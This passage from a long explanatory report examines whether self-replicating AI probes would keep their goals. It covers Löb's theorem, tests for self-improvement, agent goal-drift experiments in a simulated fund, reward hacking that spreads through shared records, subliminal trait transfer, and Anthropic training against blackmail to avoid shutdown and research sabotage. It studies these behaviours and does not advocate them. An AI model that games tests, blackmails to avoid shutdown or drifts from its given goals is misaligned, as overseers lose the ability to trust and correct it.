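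Omohundro allows three exceptions to his claim that AI systems will try to preserve their goals. The first is a machine whose goal refers to its own stored form, such as wanting the goal file to contain a zero. The second is a machine that adds a desire for revenge to its goals and shows this to its rivals so that they believe its threats. The third, the most relevant to probes, is a machine that deletes parts of its goals to save storage because it does not expect to need them. After 10,000 years among lifeless rocks, for example, a probe might delete its rules about inhabited planets. Omohundro thinks such deletions are unlikely, and a few pages of rules would take up almost no space in a terabyte of memory.

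A machine that is trying to preserve its goals also has to know whether its successor will share them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) notes that an agent will be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of its copies'. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that this doubt can be difficult to remove by proof.

Suppose a probe reasons in a formal system T, which is a fixed set of axioms and logical rules, and acts only if T proves that the action is safe. Before it builds a successor that follows the same policy, it must prove that everything the successor does will be safe. It knows only that T will have proved each of the successor's actions safe. So it must prove, for every action, that if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe.

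Löb's theorem makes this impossible for any consistent T. According to the theorem, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P", then T can prove P itself. Write □P for "T proves P", and let L be a sentence that T can show to be equivalent to "if □L, then P". Such self-referring sentences exist in any system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The proof then runs as follows, with each step inside T:

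1. If □L, then □(if □L, then P), because the two sentences are equivalent.
2. If □L, then □□L, because T can verify its own proofs.
3. Together these give: if □L, then □P.
4. The starting assumption was that if □P, then P. So if □L, then P.
5. But that is L. T has now proved L, so it can also prove □L, and P follows.

If the probe could approve its successor in this way, it could prove that any action was safe. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, applies even if the successor is no cleverer than its parent. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) observes that a machine planning to change its own code cannot even affirm that its present reasoning is sound. If a probe makes only exact copies, its builders can avoid the problem by telling it to release any copy that matches their signed design. This does not work for a design that the probe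 invents, because the builders have not signed it.

A machine can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but then each generation reasons less powerfully than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a fixed level of reasoning power. The program in *Working through a small tiling result* instead proves that whenever a later successor comes up for approval, a proof of that successor's safety will exist. It does not try to prove in advance that all future safety proofs will be correct. By this standard, the program can accept itself as a successor, although its designers still have to trust the proofs.

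The problem also affects formal models of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard models become inconsistent once they allow self-referring sentences, and presents two logics that avoid this.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that even valid proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical estimates. For example, a probe cannot prove from logic alone that a planet is uninhabited.

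### From proof to probability

More recent work mostly drops the requirement of proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. They study agents that choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to before they learned what situation they were in. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers modifying itself over the best alternative action. It therefore has no motive to remove its own safeguards.

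The assumptions are demanding. One is that the agent's separate decisions do not interfere with each other. Suppose an agent has to press a red or green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press before the second. It earns $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it will press red, although always pressing green would earn more. An agent with this weakness would have a good reason to rewrite itself.

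The theorem also covers only modifications that change a single response and do not lead to further modifications, which excludes a complete redesign. It requires the agent to know how good its best future choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They present the results as preliminary sketches.

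*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the last assumption. The agent may misjudge its future choices, but its average error shrinks to zero as it learns. An agent can meet this condition and still make mistakes forever. If it makes one in round 1, round 10, round 100 and so on, it will have made only 13 by round one trillion, so its average error will be tiny. But any one of those mistakes could be an irreversible redesign.

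### Testing a successor

A machine would probably test a new design and install it if it scored better than the old one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any such test, there is a program that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it.

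A time limit defeats this trick, because the program cannot finish running the test on itself before its own time is up. But a time limit also allows another failure, which needs no trickery. Suppose a program solves ten tasks, but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. A new version solves one task quickly and eight slowly, and gets one wrong. It scores 1, so the machine installs it, even though it solves only nine tasks. After five such updates, the program solves five tasks quickly and gets five wrong, so its score has risen from 0 to 5 while the number of tasks it can solve has halved.

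For a probe, the slow tasks could include protecting an ecosystem where damage takes centuries to appear. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally running a longer test, which would reveal the loss. A probe that takes a thousand years to build each successor would have time for much longer tests than an AI that rewrites itself every day.

A machine could instead accept only changes that come with a proof of improvement. It would then make no false approvals, but it would miss infinitely many real improvements. The theorem does not apply to a test that consults a human. Such a test would help an AI on Earth more than a probe that has to wait decades for an answer.

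A redesign can also change the test used to evaluate the next one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that guarantees established for one version must be checked again for the next, and that nobody yet knows how well they hold over long sequences of updates. Each redesign must be very reliable for the original goals to survive a long sequence. If each has a 99.99 percent chance of preserving the goals, the chance that they survive 20,000 redesigns is only about 14 percent.

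### Forbidding learning

Builders could forbid both learning and redesign to avoid their risks. The fixed neural networks that Ellery and Eiben plan for their lunar factories would rule out learning. The pair have built a two-neuron version, trained in advance, that steers a small robot around obstacles. They cite a roundworm with 302 neurons as a rough guide to how small a useful network could be.

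Fixed weights are a reasonable choice for the Moon, where engineers know the terrain and can send a replacement. A network as simple as a worm's has no concept of a person, so that concept cannot shift, but the network also could not recognise people and so could not carry out an order to protect them.

In an unfamiliar place, a larger fixed network could fail without any change to its weights. Suppose its designers taught it to recognise living planets by green vegetation. Plants around a dim red star might be black, and the probe would then mine an inhabited planet. This would not count as goal drift, since the probe would still be pursuing its original goal, but the planet would suffer the same harm as if the goal had drifted.

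Ellery and Eiben also consider allowing limited learning, by building some knowledge into the network before it starts. They argue that such partial control is more dangerous than none because it creates an illusion of control. That seems too strong. A probe that can learn about rocks but not revise its rules about inhabitants is surely safer than one that can revise everything, as long as its builders do not assume the division is perfect. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a more careful form of limited learning, in which researchers look for the smallest change that gives a trusted AI the skill it needs, then test the result thoroughly before using it.

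A ban on learning would also be hard to enforce on a capable machine. Omohundro expects such a machine to treat any barrier to improving itself as a problem to solve. If it could not edit its own code, it might build another machine to do the work, or add a layer of software on top of the code and edit that. Even with fixed weights, an AI that rereads its own notes can behave differently after a thousand years of writing them, and today's AI agents already combine fixed weights with growing records. To stop all learning, the builders would have to erase the records as well, and the probe would lose useful information such as where it had found ore.

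Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider even broader bans, in which an institution avoids technologies and philosophical ideas it does not need, or halts all technical and social change. They doubt that technical progress alone would cause much drift, and they note that stopping it too early could leave a civilisation unable to escape Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. Banning philosophy would reduce practical competence far less than halting technical progress would. It could also keep an incoherent set of values stable, since nobody would examine it closely enough to find the contradiction.

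### Goals that require reflection

For some goals, a ban on changing the probe's views would itself violate the goal. If the builders tell a probe to do what they would want after careful moral thought, it disobeys them by keeping their first opinions and refusing to consider any argument against them. If people in 1700 had sent out a machine with this instruction, freezing its views might have committed it to defending slavery forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that their methods for preventing drift would also block changes that come from reflection, which they hope many people would want.

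For a goal like this, the builders need to preserve a procedure and let its conclusions change. They can store the instructions for who should reflect, what evidence to consider and how to settle disagreements, and protect that file with codes and signatures. But a change in the probe's moral views would no longer be a sign of an error. Inspectors would have to judge how the probe reached its new views, for example by checking whether the order of the arguments had affected the result.

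Careful reflection might lead every mind to similar conclusions, perhaps because there are moral facts to discover. Probes that never communicated would then still agree, but builders who wanted to preserve other values could do so only by preventing reflection. If minds can reflect carefully and still disagree, two probes with the same signed instructions could think for a thousand years and reach opposite conclusions about whether uploads are people, even though both followed their original goal, with no copying errors in either.

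## What experiments with AI agents show about drift

Researchers can't observe a probe for a thousand years, but they can run thousands of copies of one AI model and compare their behavior. The copies start with identical weights, so copying errors can't explain why two of them behave differently. The cause must be randomness in how the model picks words, differences in what the copies have read, or further training.

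Most of the systems in these experiments are agents, which are language models that can use tools, such as a program for trading shares. An agent decides what to do based on its context, the text it reads, which includes its instructions and a growing record of what it has done. Its goal usually comes from the system prompt, the instructions at the start of that text. An agent can stop acting on its goal even when the goal is still there word for word.

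### Long tasks and inherited records

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no share served both goals. As the agent traded, it received emails and news stories that favoured the other goal but did not explicitly tell it to switch goals. For example, one email argued that an agent with the emissions goal could help pension funds by pursuing profits.

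The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent invested as instructed when it was under pressure than when it was not. If the share falls from 80 percent to 60 percent, the score is 0.2. The highest possible score is 1. After 30 simulated quarters, agents with the profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents with the emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

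Nearly all of this drift disappeared when the prompt included a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and an order to spend the whole budget on it. Some of the drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. If a fund manager is told to cut emissions and then hears that pensioners are losing money, buying a few profitable shares does not clearly mean abandoning the goal.

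In a harder test, the agent had instructions to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the agents had spent on profits, the worse they were at switching back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares in all 240 runs of this kind, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but in the hardest versions it kept a few shares that it should have sold. The other models also found it harder to sell the old shares than to buy the right new ones.

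Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the agents had not just lost track of an instruction far back in the text. When they replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of replies replaced. This suggests that agents tend to continue the patterns in their record. Most of the correlations for this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

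If agents imitate their own records, an agent that takes over another's work might also imitate the other agent's record. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the same simulated fund with models released in 2025. Without another agent's record, these newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. The experimenters then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted away from profits, and had the model continue that run for ten more quarters.

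Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, generally further than GPT-4o mini had. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a longer test, where GPT-4o mini was supposed to change goals after 32 quarters and then hand over, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. The others tended to put new money into the right shares while keeping the wrong ones they had inherited. Similarly, a new probe that took over a half-built mine on protected land might start no new mines there but keep digging the one it inherited.

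A record can also protect an old goal. In another test, a model pursued profits for 15 quarters before the experimenters rewrote its system prompt to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. This habit would have helped preserve the original goal if a fault had corrupted the instruction, but in the takeover test it preserved the mistakes.

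The results depend a good deal on the setting. Menon and colleagues also had agents order the queue in a simulated emergency room, and told them to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Deaths in the queue and messages from administrators pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. It is debatable whether treating the sickest first would be goal drift. It departs from the system prompt, but a model's developers may have trained it to care about patients before anyone wrote that prompt.

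Both studies gave agents a choice between two clearly opposed goals, which is rare in real work. In the experiment where models took over from the pressured fund manager, all runs used the same GPT-4o mini record, with ten runs per model, so the results may reflect that record as much as inheritance in general. The experiments also tested only goals given in a prompt. Goals trained into the weights might be harder to dislodge.

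### Cheating that spreads between copies

Copies that work together can also change one another's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade special treatment of the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. Cheating meant writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it expected.

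Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone but read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 in a team with an empty record and no such sentence.

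Seeing a teammate's cheat had a larger effect. In one experiment Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained, with 78 agents in each condition:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

These figures count against any safeguard that relies on a vote among copies. Suppose seven copies of GPT-4.1 vote on whether to get around a test, and each decides independently at the rates in the table. A majority votes to cheat about 0.2 percent of the time when the record contains no cheat, and 99 percent of the time when all seven see a record with one accepted cheat. The shared record causes a common-mode failure, in which every copy is pushed toward the same error, so adding more copies would make the wrong result even more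 likely.

Agents may copy a cheat both because it shows them a method that works when every honest attempt has failed and because the word "accepted" suggests that the method is allowed. Vaid found evidence for both reasons. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it rejected, but more did so when the label said accepted. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. In a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, Vaid measured internal activity associated with having permission to cheat. After the model saw an accepted cheat, this activity was about halfway between its level when the model worked alone and its level when the model was told that cheating was allowed.

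In one experiment, a copy of GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. Other copies of the same model then saw the cheats in the record, nearly all of them marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 cheated anyway. The same model could reject cheating or cheat itself, depending on its task and the text it was given. A probe whose checker and mining system run on the same model could therefore reject a bad plan and still adopt the idea, unless it keeps rejected plans out of the shared record. Vaid recommends testing whether deleting rejected submissions from the record would help.

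Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with nothing labelled as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 could do either. On one programming problem, in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

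About 21 agents (11 percent of 191) cheated, but at most six of them could have seen the planted cheat in the first round, so the others apparently worked it out for themselves rather than copying it. In a separate experiment, Vaid found that 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. In networks that worked on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the evidence for spread through large networks comes from a single programming problem.

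When the planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating in the networks reached 12 percent instead of 30. Timing made a large difference in smaller teams. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 percent copied one already accepted in the record.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. The first 14 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, so most of the detailed results describe one model. Other Claude models may also behave differently from Opus 5.5, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

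For replicators, it matters most whether the habit carries over to the next task or the next copy. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, so the fresh start removed most of the effect. Continuing the conversation is like copying a snapshot of a running system, and starting afresh with notes is like going back to the original file.

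In the stock-trading experiments, however, fresh models did pick up GPT-4o mini's drift. These models received the full record of its actions and inherited its portfolio, while Vaid's fresh agents had only notes and a new problem. A probe's builders might therefore want to give each new probe a short factual summary (where the ore is, which furnace leaks) instead of a complete history of its parent's decisions. The studies differ in too many ways for us to tell whether this would work.

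### Traits hidden in training data

Deleting suspicious records will not help if nobody can identify them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers prompt one model, the teacher, to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats. They then have it produce unrelated material, such as continuations of the sequence 845, 778, 982. A second model, the student, trains on the numbers and sometimes acquires the trait. It names the cat as its favourite animal and may start its answers with "Purrfect!"

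The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Researchers also found it in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depends on the teacher and student having the same base model, meaning the same weights before the extra training.

A toy model shows why this could matter. Suppose a model continues a sequence of numbers by adding its two weights, and the second weight also determines how much it likes cats. The student starts with weights of 1 and 1. The teacher started with the same weights but now has 1 and 3. The teacher outputs 4 and the student outputs 2. Training splits the correction of 2 equally between the student's weights, which become 2 and 2. The student now likes cats more, although it has trained only on numbers. A student from a different base might start with weights of 5 and 1. It outputs 6, so the correction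 is −2, its weights become 4 and 0, and it likes cats less than before.

Copies of a self-replicating AI would meet the condition automatically because they share a base model. If each generation learned from material the previous one produced, a changed preference could spread through mining reports that looked ordinary. A signature on the reports would prove who wrote them but wouldn't reveal the changed preference.

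Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that uses less compute by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, builders could reduce the danger by choosing a different training method. But OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so outsiders cannot easily check whether this explanation applies to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

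### How well trained values last

Training can also make good behaviour more durable. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes seriously misbehaved in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this out, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They mainly measured how often a model misbehaved in three kinds of test, which gave it a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

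Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1 percent.

Training on quite different examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice, worked just as well as training on examples that resembled the test. The dilemma set contained one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like examples. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit, whereas training on test-like examples brought little improvement outside the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training narrowly on test-like examples can be risky because it hides a problem from the test without removing it.

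They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and on stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. To test whether such gains would last, they put several versions of a small model through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The versions that had studied the constitution kept their advantage.

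That is encouraging, but the later training rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. A probe that spent five centuries earning rewards for extracting metal would be a much harder test. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewarded cheating.

Trained values can also depend on superficial things. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that training had tied the model's good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that when it played someone else, it drew on the science fiction about AIs in its training data. The descendants of a long-lived system could easily acquire new names and jobs without anyone thinking of this as a change to their goals.

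Anthropic's researchers do not regard the problem as solved. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the May results from Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods generalised well and others did not. They could tell which were which only by testing the models on situations unlike the training. Nobody can prepare all of those tests in advance for a probe in an unfamiliar star system.

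Lindsey adds that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes drift harder to diagnose. Some of Vaid's agents wrote that they had copied a cheat because the record showed it had been acceptable. A later model might copy a cheat for the same reason and leave no explanation.

### From hundreds of trials to thousands of generations

These experiments show that an AI's behaviour can drift without any copying error, and that other agents can pick up the drift. They provide almost no information about how often this would happen in a system that lasted for thousands of generations, because their samples are far too small to detect the rates that would matter.

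The best result, Claude Opus 5.5's 84 honest trials out of 84, is compatible with a true cheating rate as high as 3.5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Vaid's 3,055 honest agents would lower that limit to about one in 1,000 if each counted as an independent trial. If each generation had a one-in-1,000 chance of lasting change, a line of 20,000 generations would have about two chances in a billion of remaining unaltered. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

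A cheating rate also doesn't measure lasting change. An agent that cheats once and then shuts down leaves no descendants, and a fresh copy of its weights may behave well. But a small bias that never showed up in a short trial could accumulate if each generation learned from the one before. Researchers could test for this by running long chains, in which each agent hands its notes, records or training data to the next, and measuring how far the last agent has moved from the first. None of these studies followed more than a few handovers. Much longer chains would be practical with software, since 20,000 handovers at ten minutes each would take about 139 days.

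The agents in these experiments were also general-purpose products that nobody had designed to keep one goal for as long as possible. Builders who wanted stability could state the goal explicitly, restart each copy from the original weights, limit what each copy inherits, and post warnings before a bad example gains approval. Each of these measures reduced drift or cheating in at least one experiment, but nobody has tested them together over a long chain of copies.

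## Would copies that drop costly values outgrow the rest

A few altered copies in a fleet of 100 billion would do little harm if they stayed few. But they might multiply faster than the others if they dropped a costly value, meaning a goal or restraint that takes resources away from copying. For example, a probe might take 1,000 years to reach a new star and build a copy there, including ten years to test the copy before releasing it. A variant that skips the test finishes about 1 percent sooner. If its copies skip the test too, variants make up a growing share of the fleet.

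The argument that selection would eventually strip costly values from a fleet has five premises:

1. Variants arise, whatever codes and checks the builders use.
2. Some variants still work, and their copies inherit the change.
3. Dropping the value lets a variant copy itself faster.
4. The fleet has enough time and room for the advantage to compound.
5. Nobody stops the variants.

If any of these is false, the faithful copies keep their majority. Most of the disagreement is about how large the effect would be. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* calls it trivially true that colonising space favours values that promote expansion, but leaves open whether this matters much.

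### How an advantage compounds

In the simplest model, every machine competes with every other. If variants start with a share x₀ of the fleet and leave 1 + s times as many copies as faithful machines do, their share x after n generations is given by

x/(1 − x) = [x₀/(1 − x₀)] (1 + s)^n

The left side is the ratio of variants to faithful copies, which grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation. If one machine in 10^11 is a variant with a 1 percent advantage, its descendants will equal the faithful copies in number after about 2,500 generations. They are hard to notice for most of that time. There are only about 21,000 variants after 1,000 generations, and they still make up less than half a percent of the fleet after 2,000. Once the two groups are equal, variants take another 460 generations to make up 99 percent of the fleet.

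A variant with an advantage of 10^-12 takes about 2.5 × 10^13 generations to reach parity. At 1,000 years per generation, that is nearly two million times the age of the universe. Software could replicate much faster. If AI programs copied themselves every hour, a variant with a 1 percent advantage would reach parity in about 106 days.

The formula ignores luck, which matters a great deal while a variant is rare. If each machine leaves one surviving copy on average and the number varies at random, a variant that averages 1.01 copies still has about a 98 percent chance of dying out. In a fleet that stays at 10^11 machines, an advantage as small as 10^-12 makes a variant only about 10 percent more likely to take over than one with no advantage.

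### Where working variants would come from

Corruption of stored data is an unlikely source of changed values, because redundant copies and daily scrubbing can keep a whole fleet free of permanent errors for a billion years. Any error that did get through would be unlikely to hit the values. If they occupy a billionth of a probe's memory, only one random error in a billion would affect them.

A change that removes a restraint can spread only if the machine can still reproduce. Removing a restraint without harming reproduction is easy in von Neumann's scheme, but in a neural network a random change that did so would probably damage some skills too. A probe that saved 10 years by skipping tests but took 50 years longer to smelt its metal would reproduce more slowly than probes that kept the tests.

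Deliberate redesign avoids both of these obstacles. An AI that wants to shorten its building time will look at whatever takes time, including tests and restraints, and make sure the new version still works. Learning falls in between, since a probe rewarded for quick results may gradually stop doing things that slow it down. So the variants to worry about are mostly competent ones that some process has tried to improve.

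### Why Eigen's threshold offers no protection

Biologists have a famous result about how accurate copying must be. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen asked how long a genetic message could be before copying errors destroyed it. In his model, one sequence copies itself σ times as fast as its mutants. If the message has L symbols and each has a chance u of being wrong in a new copy, the chance of a perfect copy is Q = (1 − u)^L. The original sequence survives only if

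σQ > 1

which is roughly the same as L < (ln σ)/u. If the original copies itself twice as fast as its mutants and one symbol in 1,000 goes wrong, the message can have up to 693 symbols. With a longer message, mutants appear faster than the original can outgrow them, and the message dissolves into random variations.

A probe with 10^12 bits and an error rate of 10^-15 per bit makes a perfect copy 99.9 percent of the time. By Eigen's formula, its design would survive if it copied itself just 0.1 percent faster than its mutants. Better error-correcting codes would make the required advantage even smaller.

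This doesn't help here, because the threshold protects only the fastest copier. In the argument about costly values, the faithful type is slightly slower than some of its variants. If σ is 0.99, then σQ is below 1 even when copying is perfect. Perfect copying would prevent variants from arising through copying errors, but if one arose through redesign, its copies would be perfect too. The ratio of faithful copies to variants would then fall by about 1 percent each generation.

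The faithful type is safe only if variants are absent or suppressed, but accurate copying can delay the spread of a variant for a very long time. If a fleet makes 10^11 copies per generation and one in a trillion is a working variant with a 1 percent advantage, such a variant appears about every ten generations. Only about 2 percent of these variants avoid dying out by chance while they are still rare, so one becomes established about every 500 generations. If the chance per copying were 10^-20, the wait would be about 50 billion generations.

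### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman's 2012 reply to the argument concerns how much pursuing other values slows a civilisation's expansion. He imagined two civilisations that start colonising an empty universe from neighbouring stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible.

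Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they can put off using resources on happy lives until their probes reach the most distant galaxies they can. Until then, their probes can behave like Locusts, and the only difference is the extra memory that holds the instructions for later. A probe already needs an AI, star charts and a library of technology, which might take up many exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). He guessed that the extra instructions would add about one part in a billion to this. Since memory is only a small part of a probe's mass, the instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

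A trillionth of a 1,000-year probe generation is about 0.03 seconds. Shulman pointed out that chance differences in the spacing of stars or in meteorite damage would matter far more. He also argued that error-correcting codes and redundant copies make mutation many orders of magnitude rarer in computers than in living things.

### Burning resources for speed

Shulman was responding to the economist Robin Hanson's model of colonisation. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998), colonists land at "oases" such as stars, grow there and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody can enforce ownership of an unclaimed oasis, so the first to arrive gets it. Hanson assumes that colonists' values are varied or changeable enough, and that the process lasts long enough, for the fastest sustainable strategy to dominate the frontier.

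At that speed, each colony leaves on average one seed that survives to found another colony. If it could leave more, its descendants could give up some of the surplus to go faster and pull ahead. A colony that spent 1 percent of its resources on something other than seeds would launch about 1 percent fewer of them. If its descendants did the same at the same speed, only about four lines in 100,000 would remain after 1,000 generations. The descendants could survive by moving more slowly, but they would fall behind the frontier.

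The competition makes colonists willing to put enormous resources into each seed. Suppose only one seed in a trillion survives the journey, and seeds are lost at a constant rate along the way. Halving that rate raises the chance of survival to one in a million, so a colony would put up to a million times as many resources into each tougher seed. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns through the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Any colonists who fell behind but kept the frontier's preferences would hurry to catch up rather than build lasting civilisations.

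The last step depends on why the colonists hurry. A Locust and a patient Eudaimonian behave the same way at the frontier, so selection there favors neither. They differ only after they have fallen too far behind to catch up, when the Eudaimonian stops and builds. Commenting on Shulman's post, Hanson agreed that patient colonists could win a large share of the resources if they controlled much of the frontier at the start, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that patience.

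Deferral works less well if speed requires destroying the resources that the Eudaimonians hope to use. In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of burning a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Shulman expects the Eudaimonians to burn resources too, as long as this increases the total they end up with. In the simplest case, they would burn a galaxy if doing so won them more than one other galaxy on average, while locusts would burn it to win a thousandth of a galaxy. The locusts' advantage therefore comes from cases where the extra speed wins less than was burned. Shulman expects these cases to matter less as the reachable universe fills up, because fewer colonies are left to win.

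One commenter accepted that the penalty for carrying extra instructions might be small, but pointed out that the Eudaimonians' success also depended on their goals not mutating at the frontier into something that spread better, and on their being able to defend settled systems without using up everything in them. Hanson's model doesn't show how serious the risk of mutation is. When a correspondent suggested in 1998 that mutated replicators would settle in the places the pioneers left behind, Hanson replied by email that this sounded plausible, but he had not modelled it and said it was unclear how much such machines would mutate.

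### Restraints that cost something now

The goal of creating happy lives can wait until the race is over, but some restraints only have an effect if probes follow them during the race. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, coined the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the idea that agents with good values can copy whatever strategy works for their rivals. Carlsmith lists ways this assumption might fail. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, may have frail humans to protect, or may stop to reflect while others press on.

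Of all the restraints, a limit on copying slows growth the most. Suppose faithful probes build two copies each and then stop, while a variant and its descendants build three. Starting from one variant among 1,000 faithful probes, the variants match the faithful probes in number after about 17 generations, with about 130 million of each. This assumes there are still free stars to settle, as there usually are at an expanding frontier.

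A rule against touching inhabited planets slows expansion much less, since probes can usually go around them, but it leaves resources unused. If one star in 1,000 has an inhabited planet, faithful probes would leave about 100 million systems alone in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. A variant that ignored the rule could settle those systems even if it were slower than every faithful probe, because it would have no competition for them. Hanson similarly raises the possibility that a second, slower wave of colonists could live on what the first wave passed over. He suggests that a large mutation in the preferences of first-wave colonists could start this second wave.

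Checking copies for drift also uses resources, and Carlsmith notes that agents who don't care what their successors value can save them. The amount saved depends on the type of check. In Freitas's design, a probe takes about 250 hours to copy its memory. Rereading that memory at the same speed to compute a hash would take about 0.003 percent of a 1,000-year generation. If one variant among 10^11 probes skipped this step, its descendants would need nearly 900,000 generations to equal the rest in number. A ten-year trial of a new probe's behaviour would take 1 percent of the generation, so a variant that skipped the trial would need only about 2,500 generations.

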